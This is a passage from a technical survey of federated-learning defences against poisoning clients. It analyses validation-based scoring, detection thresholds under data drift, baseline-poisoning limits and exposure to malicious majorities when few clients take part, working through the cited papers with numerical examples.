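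Suppose four clients take part in a round. A and B have no examples of class 3, C has some, and D is malicious. The exponent $s_2$ is 3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on class 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Loss on class 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Loss on class 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Score | 31.5 | 31.5 | 50.25 | −5.25 |
| Weight | 28% | 28% | 44% | 0% |

Client C is slightly worse than A and B on the common classes but gets the largest weight because only it has learned class 3. Krum would probably have chosen A or B.

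The server adjusts the exponent $s_2$ each round during training. It builds five candidate models, using the current $s_2$ and values 0.5 and 5 above and below it, and keeps the one with the lowest validation loss. A high exponent helps when an attack damages only one class. With ten classes, the baselines in step 4 add up to 90 points. If two of ten clients ruin the same class, they lose only 7.5 points before the multiplier, so they keep some weight until the multiplier reaches 12. For it to reach 12, the average loss on that class must be about 2.3 times the overall average when $s_2 = 3$, but only about 1.4 times when $s_2 = 8$.

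### What FedVal's tests found

Valadi and colleagues compared FedVal with MultiKrum and with LFR, an earlier method that removes the fixed share of clients with the highest validation loss. When 10% or 20% of clients relabelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10, both FedVal and LFR protected the model almost completely. In a harder test, 40% and then 80% of clients sent updates designed to damage the whole model. FedVal still converged without major difficulty, while LFR and MultiKrum failed even at 40%.

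This result is plausible because a method that relies on trusted data doesn't need an honest majority. But the comparison put LFR at a disadvantage, because LFR removed 40% of clients per round. With 80% of clients malicious, at least two thirds of the updates it kept would have come from attackers on average, even with a perfect ranking.

The score function also doesn't guarantee the result. Suppose a share $p$ of clients all have the same raised loss on every class, while the rest share a lower one. The size of the gap cancels out, and each class contributes

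$$9 - \frac{3}{2p} \;\text{ to a high-loss client and }\; 9 + \frac{3}{2(1-p)} \;\text{ to a low-loss client.}$$

If 10% of clients are malicious, they score −6 per class and get no weight. If 80% are malicious, they score 7.1 and the honest clients score 16.5, but the malicious clients together get 63% of the weight. In the experiments, the attack presumably hurt some classes more than others, which would let the exponent amplify the penalties.

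One attacker can also help another avoid detection. Suppose nine clients have a loss of 0.5 on some class and a subtle attacker has a loss of 1.5, which gives the attacker a score of −6. If an accomplice replaces one of the nine and sends a model with a loss of 100, the average rises so much that the subtle attacker scores 10.5, close to an honest client's 10.7. Valadi and colleagues acknowledge that colluders could manipulate the averages but consider this mostly irrelevant to classification, where they say the loss has an inherent limit. However, cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has no upper limit unless the software imposes one, so a server using this method should cap it.

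The fairness tests come closer to the problem of drift. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from 3,597 people, each treated as a client. Each digit has about four times as many examples as each letter, and lowercase letters are the rarest. FedVal raised accuracy on lowercase letters from 32% under FedAvg to 53%, while accuracy on the other characters was similar. In another test, 70% of clients had no examples of two CIFAR-10 classes. Accuracy on those classes stayed near zero under most methods, but FedVal learned them. This is good evidence that validation can accept unusual and useful clients, provided the server already has labelled examples of the kind of data they hold.

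The server may need only a few validation examples. On CIFAR-10, one per class was enough against the untargeted attack and 7.5 per class against the relabelling of horses, so Valadi and colleagues suggest ten per class. Ten examples give an imprecise estimate of accuracy. If the true accuracy for a class is 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points. Testing every client on the same ten images removes some of this noise from the comparison, and loss is a finer measure than accuracy. But ten images may include none from a minority of patients. If 10% of a hospital group's pneumonia images come from a new scanner, a random sample of ten has a 35% chance of missing them all.

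### WeiDetect

Later work changed how the server uses validation scores and, more importantly for drift, who supplies the validation data. In *WeiDetect* (Sameera, Vinod and colleagues, 2025), the server still holds the data, but it accepts or rejects updates instead of weighting them as in FedVal. The clients train a model to classify network traffic.

1. The server computes each client's F1 score $v$ on a fixed auxiliary dataset.
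2. It fits a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve that engineers often use to model failure times, to the scores. The distribution gives the probability of a score no higher than $v$ as
$$F(v) = 1 - e^{-(v/\lambda)^\beta},$$
where the data determine $\lambda$ and $\beta$.
3. It keeps the $T$ clients with the highest values of $F(v)$ and averages their models equally.

Because $F(v)$ always rises with $v$, the clients with the highest probabilities are those with the highest F1 scores. The Weibull fit also doesn't determine how many clients to keep, because the algorithm takes $T$ as given. The results therefore support ranking clients on validation data, but they aren't evidence that the Weibull distribution helps.

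WeiDetect performed well against the attacks in the study. The main tests used two public datasets, CIC-Darknet2020 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and 20 clients with uneven data, three of them malicious. The malicious clients altered examples of one or three classes so that the model would misclassify that traffic. In one test on CIC-Darknet2020, the attack cut recall on the targeted class from 76.1% to 3.6% under FedAvg, while recall with WeiDetect was 74.6%. Overall F1 was 89.8% without an attack. Under attack, it was 76.0% with FedAvg and 87.0% with WeiDetect.

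A server that checks only an overall score can miss the complete loss of one class. In the test on CIC-Darknet2020, Krum's recall on the targeted class fell to zero when attackers altered 30% of their examples of it, yet its overall F1 was still 75%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, overall F1 barely distinguished the defences. In most of the tests with one targeted class, WeiDetect and FLAME both scored about 93% and undefended FedAvg scored about 92%, although WeiDetect had much better recall on the targeted class.

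Scoring each class separately can still miss a backdoor if no validation example contains its trigger. If the trigger occurs naturally in one image in 10,000, a validation set of 1,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none. The relabelling attack tested in FedVal, which Valadi and colleagues call a backdoor, was easier to catch because it made the model misclassify ordinary pictures of horses, which were in the validation data.

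WeiDetect's auxiliary dataset is poorly suited to assessing new behaviour because the server fills it with examples that a model already classifies correctly with more than 90% confidence. A client can lose points for forgetting this familiar traffic but gains none for learning to recognise something new. Sameera and colleagues intend the method to exclude low-quality models as well as malicious ones. They acknowledge that honest clients with unbalanced data can produce low-quality models, but they don't report how many honest clients the method excluded.

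### When the validation data are out of date

Suppose some hospitals replace their scanners, but all of the server's validation images come from the old ones. A hospital with new scanners sends an update that raises accuracy on new-scanner images from 55% to 85% and lowers it on old-scanner images from 90% to 86%. The server measures only the four-point loss and rejects the update. If 40% of current patients have new-scanner images, the update would have raised accuracy across all current patients from 76% to 85.6%.

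The server can correct this without replacing the whole validation set. If a share $q$ of the images come from the new scanner, the measured change is $30q - 4(1-q)$ points, which is positive once $q$ exceeds 12%.

Concept drift, in which the right labels for some familiar inputs change, is harder to correct. Suppose an update that learns the new labels raises accuracy on examples with those labels from 40% to 85%, but lowers it on examples with the old labels from 90% to 40%. If a fraction $q$ of the server's validation examples have the new labels, measured accuracy changes by $45q - 50(1-q)$ percentage points, so the server rejects the update until $q$ reaches about 53%. In the meantime, it favours clients that haven't adapted, including any attacker who keeps submitting old data to make the old pattern appear to hold.

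When drift is staggered, the weight FedVal's formula gives an adapted client depends on how many clients have adapted. On stale validation data, adapted clients have higher losses than the others. Suppose the other clients' losses are equal and the adapted clients' losses are higher by the same amount on every class. Then the adapted clients get no weight until more than one in six clients has adapted, however small their extra loss is. When half have adapted, each of them gets half the weight of an unchanged client. Once all have adapted, the weights are equal again, because FedVal compares clients only with one another.

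Comparing a client with the previous shared model can instead make the server reject everyone. Twarakavi and Nadendla (2026), in *StratFL*, expect an honest client's loss on the server's validation data to satisfy

$$\ell_{k,t} < (1-\epsilon)\,\ell_{t-1},$$

where $\ell_{t-1}$ is the loss of the last shared model and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. They argue that a client whose model does worse than the last shared one must be compromised. The server averages the evidence over several rounds to catch attackers who poison only occasionally.

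Drift breaks this assumption. If every hospital changes its scanners and the validation images stay the same, every honest client may fail the test for as long as it is adapting to the new scanners. Even without drift, honest clients will start to fail once the model has nearly converged, because no client can keep reducing the loss by a fixed percentage. Twarakavi and Nadendla's formula for the server's belief, as printed, also assigns a higher probability of compromise to clients with lower losses, so its sign is presumably reversed.

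### Letting clients do the checking

Clients usually have the newest data, so a server can ask some of them to test the others' updates. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that a client receiving another's model may be able to reconstruct private training data from it, and that a malicious client can report false test results.

FLShield sends validators blends of several clients' updates to protect privacy. Each validator reports how much the blended model reduces the loss on each class, compared with the last shared model. Reporting by class makes honest validators' results more alike even when their class mixes differ, so false reports are easier to filter out. The server ranks the blended models by their worst result on any class and keeps the top half.

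Ranking by the worst class guards against attacks on a single class, but it ignores a large gain on another class. In the X-ray example, using changes in accuracy in place of changes in loss, the worst result is 0 for a typical clinic, −2 for the tuberculosis clinic and −49 for the attacker. If the round included three typical clinics, the tuberculosis clinic would rank fourth of five. Without blending, it would be excluded, whereas FedVal would probably give it extra weight.

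Checking individual updates also conflicts with a common privacy measure. Someone who sees a client's update can sometimes reconstruct images or text from it. Secure aggregation prevents this by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates. In one version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.10, −0.10 and 0.05. With secret numbers of 7 for the first pair, 4 for the first and third clients, and −2 for the second and third, they send:

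- 0.10 + 7 + 4 = 11.10
- −0.10 − 7 − 2 = −9.10
- 0.05 − 4 + 2 = −1.95

The sum is 0.05, the same as without the secret numbers, but the separate values reveal almost nothing. Real systems use much larger random numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so each value looks completely random. The server can't compute an update's norm, compare its direction with others or test it on validation data, so most of the detectors described so far don't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

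*SLVR* (2025) resolves the conflict with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from data that none of them can see. It relies on secret sharing, in which a client might split the number 12 into 5, −20 and 27 and give one part to each of three parties. No party learns the number from its own part, but together they can add and multiply numbers hidden this way. SLVR keeps both the updates and the clients' validation examples hidden, but can still check an update's norm or measure its accuracy on other clients' private data.

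These checks use clients' own data, so clients could supply new examples as their data shift. For instance, a hospital with a new scanner could help test other hospitals' updates on its latest images. But a malicious client could also supply mislabelled examples.

The privacy adds a lot of computation, because the parties generally have to communicate to multiply hidden numbers. If a small network needs 400,000 multiplications to classify an image, testing 30 updates on 100 images each would take 1.2 billion multiplications per round. Using fewer images reduces the computation but makes the scores noisier. A norm check also needs much less computation, about one multiplication per parameter, but it can't show whether the update is useful.

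### Synthetic validation data

A server can also generate validation examples. *FedFG* (Wang, Pan and Yao, 2026) divides each client's model into a private part, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns features into a label. Each client also trains a generator to imitate the features of its own images, and sends the server only the classifier and the generator.

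The server averages all the generators and uses the result to produce synthetic features for each class. It then scores every classifier on its accuracy and on how far its predictions differ from those of other clients, and excludes any that fail either test.

The server averages the generators before it excludes anyone, so malicious clients can influence the synthetic data used to evaluate them. Their influence depends on their accuracy scores from the previous round, which the server carries forward even for clients it excluded. An attacker who scores well on the synthetic data can therefore keep influencing it.

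Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges, but the proof assumes that the server identifies all honest clients correctly with high probability. Their experiments divided standard image datasets unevenly among clients and didn't change the data over time. If one hospital in ten had a new scanner, the averaged generator would still mostly reflect the old scanners, which would count against that hospital, and so would the comparison with other clients.

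### Who can vouch for a new concept

Each way of keeping validation data current relies on somebody to supply the right answers.

| Remedy | Who must be trustworthy | Who labels a new concept | How attackers can corrupt the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server collects new data | The server and its labellers | Experts at the server, or later outcomes | By tampering with the data the server collects |
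| Clients check one another | Enough of the validating clients and, with secure computation, enough of the parties that run it | The clients whose data have changed | By reporting false results or supplying mislabelled examples |
| Clients train a generator | Enough of the clients that contribute to it | Nobody separately, because the labels come from clients' training data | By poisoning the generator |

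Collecting validation data independently of the clients is the safest option where feasible. Some tasks don't need an expert to label the data. For example, a truck measures its own energy use, and a phone's owner types the next word. But those labels are on the client's device, so the server would need its own trucks or phones. Other labels arrive late. A lender may wait months to find out which borrowers default, and until then its validation data reflect earlier economic conditions.

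Client checks avoid that delay only if the server can decide which clients to believe. Suppose two of ten validating hospitals have the new scanner and find that an update raises accuracy by 30 points, while the other eight find that it lowers accuracy by 4 points. A server that uses the median change (−4) rejects the update, while one that uses the mean (+2.8) accepts it.

Now suppose the two are malicious and are vouching for an accomplice's poisoned update. They can produce the same ten results, so the server still can't tell the two cases apart, just as it couldn't from the updates themselves. Secure computation guarantees that the arithmetic is right but not that the labels are true, and because it hides the examples, no one can inspect them. The server needs outside evidence, such as a few new-scanner images that an independent radiologist has labelled.

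## Setting detection thresholds when the data change

The server needs a cut-off to act on a suspicion score, whether the score comes from peers, history or validation data. It can fix the cut-off in advance, recompute it from the clients' scores in each round, or learn it from recent rounds. These choices can give very different results when honest clients' data drift.

### Three kinds of cut-off

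Suppose 20 clients take part in every round, and honest clients' scores normally lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The fixed rule flags any score above 1.5. The per-round rule flags the two highest scores. The history rule flags any score more than 0.5 above the average of the scores it accepted over the last five rounds. The table shows how many clients each rule flags in the first round after a change.

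| Situation | Fixed | Per-round | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All 20 honest clients drift to about 2.0 | 20 | 2 | 20 |
| Three honest clients drift to about 2.0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Four attackers arrive, scoring 2.0 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Four attackers arrive, scoring 1.4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The fixed rule keeps rejecting all 20 drifted clients until somebody changes the cut-off. GShield's frozen baseline has the same problem. The per-round rule handles shared drift because it depends only on rank, but it flags two honest clients when nothing is wrong and misses two of the four attackers.

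The history rule can follow gradual drift. If every score rises by 0.1 per round, the average of the last five rounds lags 0.3 behind the current average. The cut-off is then 0.2 above the current average, which is enough to accept everyone. If scores rise by 0.3 per round, the rule rejects everyone by the third round. With no new accepted scores to update it, the cut-off stops moving and the rejection becomes permanent. A server can avoid this by calculating the cut-off from all scores, including rejected ones, but that also includes attackers' scores.

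None of the rules can distinguish the three drifted clients from three attackers with the same scores. The per-round rule accepts one of the drifted clients only because it has already flagged two.

### SD-CSFL's percentile thresholds

In *SD-CSFL*, Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues recompute two cut-offs in every round. Their server scores each client's model on artificial images, so it needs no client data for the test. They used Stable Diffusion to generate exaggerated, painterly images of each class, 14,523 for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a dataset of 525 bird species. The server samples rare classes more often to balance the set.

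The score measures how uncertain a model is about these images. If the model gives class $k$ probability $P_{jk}$ on image $j$, its entropy on that image is

$$H_j = -\sum_k P_{jk} \log P_{jk},$$

and the client's score is the average over the images. With ten classes, a model that gives every class 10% has an entropy of 2.30. One that gives a single class 90% and divides the rest equally has an entropy of 0.54. The formula doesn't use the right answer, so a model that confidently calls every horse a deer can score the same as one that confidently recognises horses.

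Alharbi and colleagues expect honest clients to have similar scores. They argue that backdoors raise entropy because the model has to learn two conflicting tasks, and that some other attacks raise it by adding noise. The server sets its thresholds at two percentiles of the current scores,

$$\tau_{\text{low}} = Q_{\delta/2}, \qquad \tau_{\text{high}} = Q_{1-\delta/2},$$

where $Q_p$ is the score below which a share $p$ of clients fall. It flags every client outside this band. Alharbi and colleagues call $\delta$ the false-positive budget, the highest acceptable probability of rejecting an honest client in a round.

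But $\delta$ is also the share of all clients that the rule flags. With 30 honest clients and $\delta = 0.2$, it flags the three clients with the lowest scores and the three with the highest, even if all 30 clients are nearly identical. The experiments used $\delta = 0.60$, which keeps only the middle 40% and would reject 18 of 30 honest clients in a round without attackers.

In every experiment with 30 clients, attackers controlled 20%, 40% or 60% of the clients. For the 40% case on CIFAR-10, Alharbi and colleagues report detection rates at three values of $\delta$. The table compares the rates for the more even of their two data splits with the number of clients the rule should flag.

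| $\delta$ | Clients the rule flags, of 30 | Attackers caught, of 12 | Honest clients flagged, of 18 | Total implied by the reported rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 75%, or 9 | 8%, or about 1 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 18 | 100%, or 12 | 17%, or 3 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 22 | 100%, or 12 | 27%, or about 5 | 17 |

The totals don't match, so the reported rates can't come from the rule as printed. At $\delta = 0.60$, catching all 12 attackers would mean flagging six of the honest clients (33%). The 20% false-positive rate reported for the more uneven split is also too low.

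The rule flags only the nine highest-scoring and nine lowest-scoring clients, so it could detect all the attackers only if some of them had unusually low scores. If all 12 attackers have the highest scores, as the argument about backdoors suggests, the rule catches nine of them. It also flags half of the honest clients, the nine with the lowest scores. If 18 attackers had the highest scores, the rule would accept nine of them and three honest clients.

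The results for the trained models avoid this counting problem, and they favour SD-CSFL over most of the defences it was compared with. They also suggest that some attackers got through, since a backdoor could not enter the model if the filter removed every attacker in every round. *Robust Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Malicious Attacks* (Alharbi, 2025), a thesis that covers the same method, reports that one adaptive backdoor succeeded on less than 20% of triggered images when 20% of clients were malicious. Its success rate reached about 40% when 40% of clients were malicious and about 60% when 60% were.

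Alharbi and colleagues say that recomputing the thresholds makes the method resilient to client drift, but their experiments did not change clients' data over time. Shared drift that raises every score equally would leave the same clients flagged, but a hospital that drifts alone could move outside the band. In the method's standard version, a flagged client doesn't receive the next shared model and continues from its own, which could make it look still more unusual. Alharbi and colleagues also acknowledge that the percentiles need careful tuning and that detection depends on how well the artificial images represent clients' data.

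### What a conformal guarantee requires

Alharbi and colleagues justify their false-positive budget with conformal prediction, a method for setting cut-offs without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In its standard form, it works like this:

1. The server collects scores from $m$ clients known to be honest.
2. It sorts them and sets the cut-off at the $k$th smallest, where $k = \lceil (1-\delta)(m+1) \rceil$.
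3. It flags a new client whose score is above the cut-off.

With 99 known scores and $\delta = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. A new honest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it is flagged only if it lands in the top five. The chance of a false positive is therefore at most 5%.

This reasoning holds only if the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but scores that rise over time aren't, because the newest score is more likely than the others to be the highest.

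Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off initially flags 5% of them. If drift then raises the average score by one standard deviation, the same cut-off flags 26% of honest scores, and if it raises the average by two, the cut-off flags 64%. Recalibrating restores the 5% rate only if the server can collect new scores that it knows are honest.

SD-CSFL's thresholds come from the scores of the clients under test, including any attackers. The artificial images provide a common test but not a set of scores from known honest clients. If every client is honest, the budget holds almost by definition, because the rule flags a share $\delta$ of them. With a malicious share $\beta$, the false-positive rate among honest clients can reach

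$$\frac{\delta}{1-\beta}, \quad \text{up to a maximum of 100\%.}$$

At $\delta = 0.60$ and $\beta = 0.40$, attackers could make up 100% of the accepted clients. If the scores of all 12 attackers fell in the middle of the ranking, they would fill the accepted band, and the server would reject all 18 honest clients. Attackers might find this hard to arrange without knowing the other scores, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out.

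Even a valid conformal guarantee limits only the average error rate, so the errors can still fall on the same clinic in every round. Exchangeability fails if the server evaluates that clinic separately, because its scores come from a different distribution than the others'.

### Guessing the number of attackers

Choosing a percentile amounts to guessing how many clients are malicious. Robust aggregation rules need a similar guess. The trimmed mean, for example, removes $\hat f$ values from each end, where $\hat f$ is the number of attackers the server expects.

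Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse what happens when the estimated number of Byzantine clients, $\hat f$, differs from the true number, $f$. They prove that an underestimate can cause training to fail. If two attackers send enormous values and the trimmed mean removes only one value from each end, the other attacker's value stays in the average and can move it arbitrarily far, so training can diverge.

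Overestimates do less damage, but they also have a cost. The robustness coefficient introduced earlier compares a rule's squared error with the variance of the honest updates. For a rule designed to tolerate $\hat f \geq f$ attackers among $n$ clients, Chen and colleagues prove that this coefficient is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n-f-\hat f}.$$

With 20 clients and no attackers, raising the guessed number of attackers from 2 to 8 increases this lower bound from 0.11 to 0.67. Suppose drift leads eight honest clients to send updates of 1, while the other twelve send 0. A rule that can withstand eight attackers has to return 0, because the eight might be malicious and the other twelve agree exactly. The true average is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16. Dividing by the variance of 0.24 gives 0.67. If the server guards against only two attackers, the corresponding example has two drifted clients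 and a ratio of 0.11.

The bound comes from a worst case, but Chen and colleagues also found the trade-off in experiments. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, using the trimmed mean to aggregate the clients' updates. When there were attackers, they sent random noise. The table gives accuracy for very uneven data (α = 0.1) and nearly even data (α = 10).

| Guess $\hat f$ | No attackers, uneven | No attackers, nearly even | Four attackers, uneven | Four attackers, nearly even |
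|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | 80.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| 4 | 48.5% | 77.9% | 54.6% | 75.8% |
| 7 | 43.4% | 77.9% | 43.7% | 74.0% |

On the uneven data, guessing three attackers when there were four reduced accuracy to near the 10% expected from chance. Guessing seven instead of four reduced accuracy by 11 percentage points on the uneven data but by less than two on the nearly even data. When clients resemble one another, a high guess therefore guards against undercounting attackers with fairly little loss of accuracy. Staggered drift can increase that loss by making clients less alike.

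When the trimming rule was set for four attackers on the uneven data, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none. Many of the trimmed values were probably the attackers' random noise, which left more honest values in the average. With no attackers, every trimmed value was honest.

Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, prove that the more attackers a rule can tolerate, the larger its worst-case error when there are none. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the paper, the trimmed mean achieves the lowest possible coefficient in this case, $\hat f/(n-\hat f)$, where $\hat f$ is the guessed number of attackers and $n$ is the number of clients. The coordinate-wise median has no adjustable guess, and its coefficient with 20 clients is 0.82, the same as for a trimmed mean with a guess of nine.

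These results assume that attackers can send any update. If they can only relabel their data, a low guess may be safer. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) proves that the error of robust rules grows with the square of the differences between honest clients, while the error of plain averaging depends on the share of poisoned clients and how far they can move their updates. Averaging can therefore have a lower error when honest clients differ greatly, even under attack.

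A server could use its detector to estimate the number of attackers, as the industrial system described earlier does. But if honest clients drift, the detector may count them as attackers and raise the estimate. The aggregation rule then suppresses minority updates more strongly, just when the model should be learning from them. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* (November 2026) still lists adapting to an unknown share of attackers as an open problem.

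### How attackers can move a baseline

An attacker can shift a baseline that adapts to honest drift. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can move one kind of adaptive baseline. The detector in the paper monitors computer traffic, not client updates, but a server that compares updates with a running average faces much the same problem.

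The detector keeps the average of past examples, called the centroid, and accepts a new example if it lies within a fixed radius of that average. Every accepted example moves the centroid. An attacker who wants the detector to accept a distant target therefore sends examples at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target. Each one passes the test and moves the region slightly closer to the target.

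If the detector remembers everything, each new example counts for less. Starting from $n$ honest examples, $i$ attack examples can move the centroid by at most

$$\ln\!\left(1+\frac{i}{n}\right)$$

radii. If it keeps a fixed memory equivalent to $n$ examples, they can move it by $i/n$ radii. With $n = 100$, moving the centroid three radii takes at least 1,909 examples under unlimited memory but only 300 under fixed memory.

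Unlimited memory also slows the detector's adjustment to honest drift. If honest data jump to a new value and the detector accepts the new examples, a centroid based on 100 old examples needs 900 new ones to move 90% of the way. After 10,000 old examples, it needs 90,000. A centroid based on only the latest 100 examples moves all the way after 100 new ones, however long the detector has been running.

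These calculations assume that the attacker supplies all the new examples. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$, honest examples pull the centroid back. An attack example pulls it forward by one radius, and an honest one pulls it back in proportion to the distance $D$ it has already moved. The two effects balance when $\nu = (1-\nu)D$, so the average displacement approaches

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

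radii. This is 0.11 radii if attackers supply 10% of the examples, 0.25 if they supply 20%, and a full radius if they supply half. However patient they are, they can't raise this average limit without increasing their share.

In the 20-client example, the margin of 0.5 acts as the radius. Four attackers who always score just below the history rule's cut-off could therefore raise the baseline by about 0.125, which would move the cut-off from 1.5 to about 1.625.

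In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) tested the limit on real web traffic with 20 types of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on how far each type lay outside the accepted region. For the hardest type, which was predicted to need 15.2%, the simulated poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. This is good evidence that the formula holds when honest traffic has a stable average.

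Drift weakens the limit in two ways. First, the theorem assumes that honest examples stay centred on the original baseline. If their average moves and the detector still accepts them all, the same balance limits the baseline's distance from the new honest average rather than the old one. Second, the theorem assumes that the detector accepts every honest example. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server starts rejecting 50 honest clients whose data have drifted, the attackers' share of accepted updates doubles to 20%, and the limit rises from 0.11 to 0.25 radii.

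Widening the accepted region would keep more honest clients in, but it would also let attackers move the baseline further, because the limit on that movement scales with the region's radius. Malicious updates can also go undetected in the added space. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* finds that older attacks became much more effective once attackers scaled them to the larger spread of honest updates.

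Kloft and Laskov also propose a safeguard that stops the detector from learning when false positives become too frequent, because poisoning that moves the baseline far enough makes the detector reject honest traffic. In their tests, the detector initially had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and they suggest stopping updates at 0.5%. But honest drift also raises the false-positive rate, so the safeguard would freeze the baseline when it most needs updating, as happened with the history rule. A federated server also can't measure this rate without knowing that some of the flagged clients are honest.

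### Limiting how the baseline moves

A server can limit how quickly its baseline changes, delay those changes, or keep the baseline close to a trusted reference. All three methods restrict attackers, but they also restrict how the baseline adapts to honest drift, each in a different way.

Suppose the baseline starts at 0 and tracks the median score of all clients, so rejecting clients doesn't stop it from updating. A rate limit lets the baseline move at most 0.5 per round. With delayed updating, the server waits ten rounds before using each new median. A trusted anchor keeps the baseline within 4 of a reference the server trusts. The table shows how far each baseline falls behind honest drift, and how far an attacker who controlled the median could move it.

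| | Rate limit | Delayed updating | Trusted anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap over 20 rounds after a sudden honest shift of 10 | 4.75 | 5 | 6 |
| Gap after 100 rounds of honest drift at 0.3 per round | 0 | 3 | 26 |
| Furthest an attacker could move the baseline in 100 rounds | 50 | No limit, but ten rounds late | 4 |

A rate limit works well for slow drift because the threshold can keep up without any delay. After the sudden shift, the threshold takes 20 rounds to catch up. The limit also slows attackers, which mainly gives the server time to notice them, but it doesn't cap what they can do in the long run.

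With delayed updating, the baseline does not reflect a sudden shift at all for ten rounds, then adjusts to it all at once. The delay helps only if the server receives new evidence in the meantime, such as an independent radiologist's labels for some new images. Otherwise, it postpones the effects of honest drift and poisoning equally. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching data for perhaps 24 hours before learning from them, so that the system can estimate its false-positive rate more reliably.

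Only the trusted anchor sets a lasting limit on the attacker, but it also restricts honest drift more than the other options do. Once honest scores have moved by more than 4, the gap keeps growing until someone updates the reference. This may be acceptable if the server can collect trusted data every month. But if its only trusted images come from old scanners, it would keep treating images from new scanners as abnormal.

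A server could combine these limits by letting the baseline move up to 0.5 per round, but never more than 4 from the anchor, and requiring new trusted evidence before moving the anchor. The baseline could then follow slow drift at first, but a large change would need confirmation.

The operator could use a few clients it controls to help tell whether a change in the baseline comes from drift or poisoning. If their scores move with the baseline, the change is probably real drift. If the baseline has moved but their scores haven't, poisoning becomes more likely, though drift may not have reached those clients yet.

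## Detection when the number of participants changes

In the threshold examples so far, the same clients took part in every round. In most real systems, only some clients take part in each round, and their share, called the participation rate, rises and falls. This causes three problems. A small round may by chance contain more attackers than honest clients. A client that seldom takes part leaves too short a history to judge. And a change in which clients are online can look like data drift even though no client's data has changed.

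### Malicious majorities in small rounds

Robust aggregation rules and peer tests depend on who is in the current round, not on the whole population. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, call a round exposed when the malicious share of its participants reaches the limit $\tau$ that the aggregation rule can tolerate. If the server draws $k$ clients at random from $N$, of whom $f$ are malicious, the probability that exactly $i$ of the $k$ are malicious is

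$$\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{k-i}\bigg/\binom{N}{k}.$$

Summing this over all $i \geq \tau k$ gives the probability $P$ that the round is exposed. If rounds are independent, the probability of at least one exposed round among $W$ rounds is $1-(1-P)^W$.

Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the rule fails once they make up half of a round.

| Clients per round | Probability that at least half are malicious | Probability of at least one such round in 500 |
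|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.66% | 96% |
| 10 | 0.067% | 29% |
| 20 | About 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 190,000 |

Rules with stricter limits on the number of malicious clients do worse. Krum can tolerate only one among five, and about 7.7% of five-client rounds contain two or more.

Maric and Abbas caution that real rounds may not be independent, since satellite visibility, weather and scheduling can bring the same clients back in consecutive rounds. If the same five clients stayed for ten rounds at a time, the chance of attackers ever holding a majority in 500 rounds would fall from 96% to 28%, but each majority would last ten rounds.

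Exposure doesn't always rise when participation falls. In the paper's main simulation, 30 of 200 clients are malicious and the limit on the malicious share of a round is 0.33. One attacker exposes a round of three but not a round of four, so adding a fourth participant lowers the probability of exposure from 39% to 11%.

Exposure also doesn't mean that the attack succeeds. Maric and Abbas stress that the outcome also depends on the aggregation rule, the attack, the honest updates and the state of the model. They simulated attackers who flip the sign of their updates against a server that uses the coordinate-wise median. At 30% participation, the squared error of the model's parameters fell below 0.001. At 3%, it levelled off at about 0.01, which is clearly worse, but the model didn't collapse.

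The exposure figures also overstate the danger in this simulation, because the median can withstand a malicious share of up to one half. At 3% participation, the paper reports an exposure of about 21%. Its formula gives about 16%, and only about 5% if the limit on the malicious share is set to one half.

A different attack can do much more damage in a single round where attackers outnumber honest clients. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) simulated it in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*. The attackers behaved honestly until they had a majority in a round, then sent an update that pulled the model back to its starting point. With 5 of 20 clients malicious and four taking part at a time, attackers have a majority in about 3% of rounds. Without extra protection, training made no lasting progress. Attackers who can choose when to take part can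 gain a majority more often by joining when few honest clients are online.

### Histories too short to judge

Comparing a client with its own past doesn't require an honest majority, but it does require a past. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, calculate how much. Suppose an attacker adds the same bias $b$ to every update, and the updates also vary randomly with standard deviation $\sigma$. To detect the bias, a standard test needs

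$$K \;\geq\; \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

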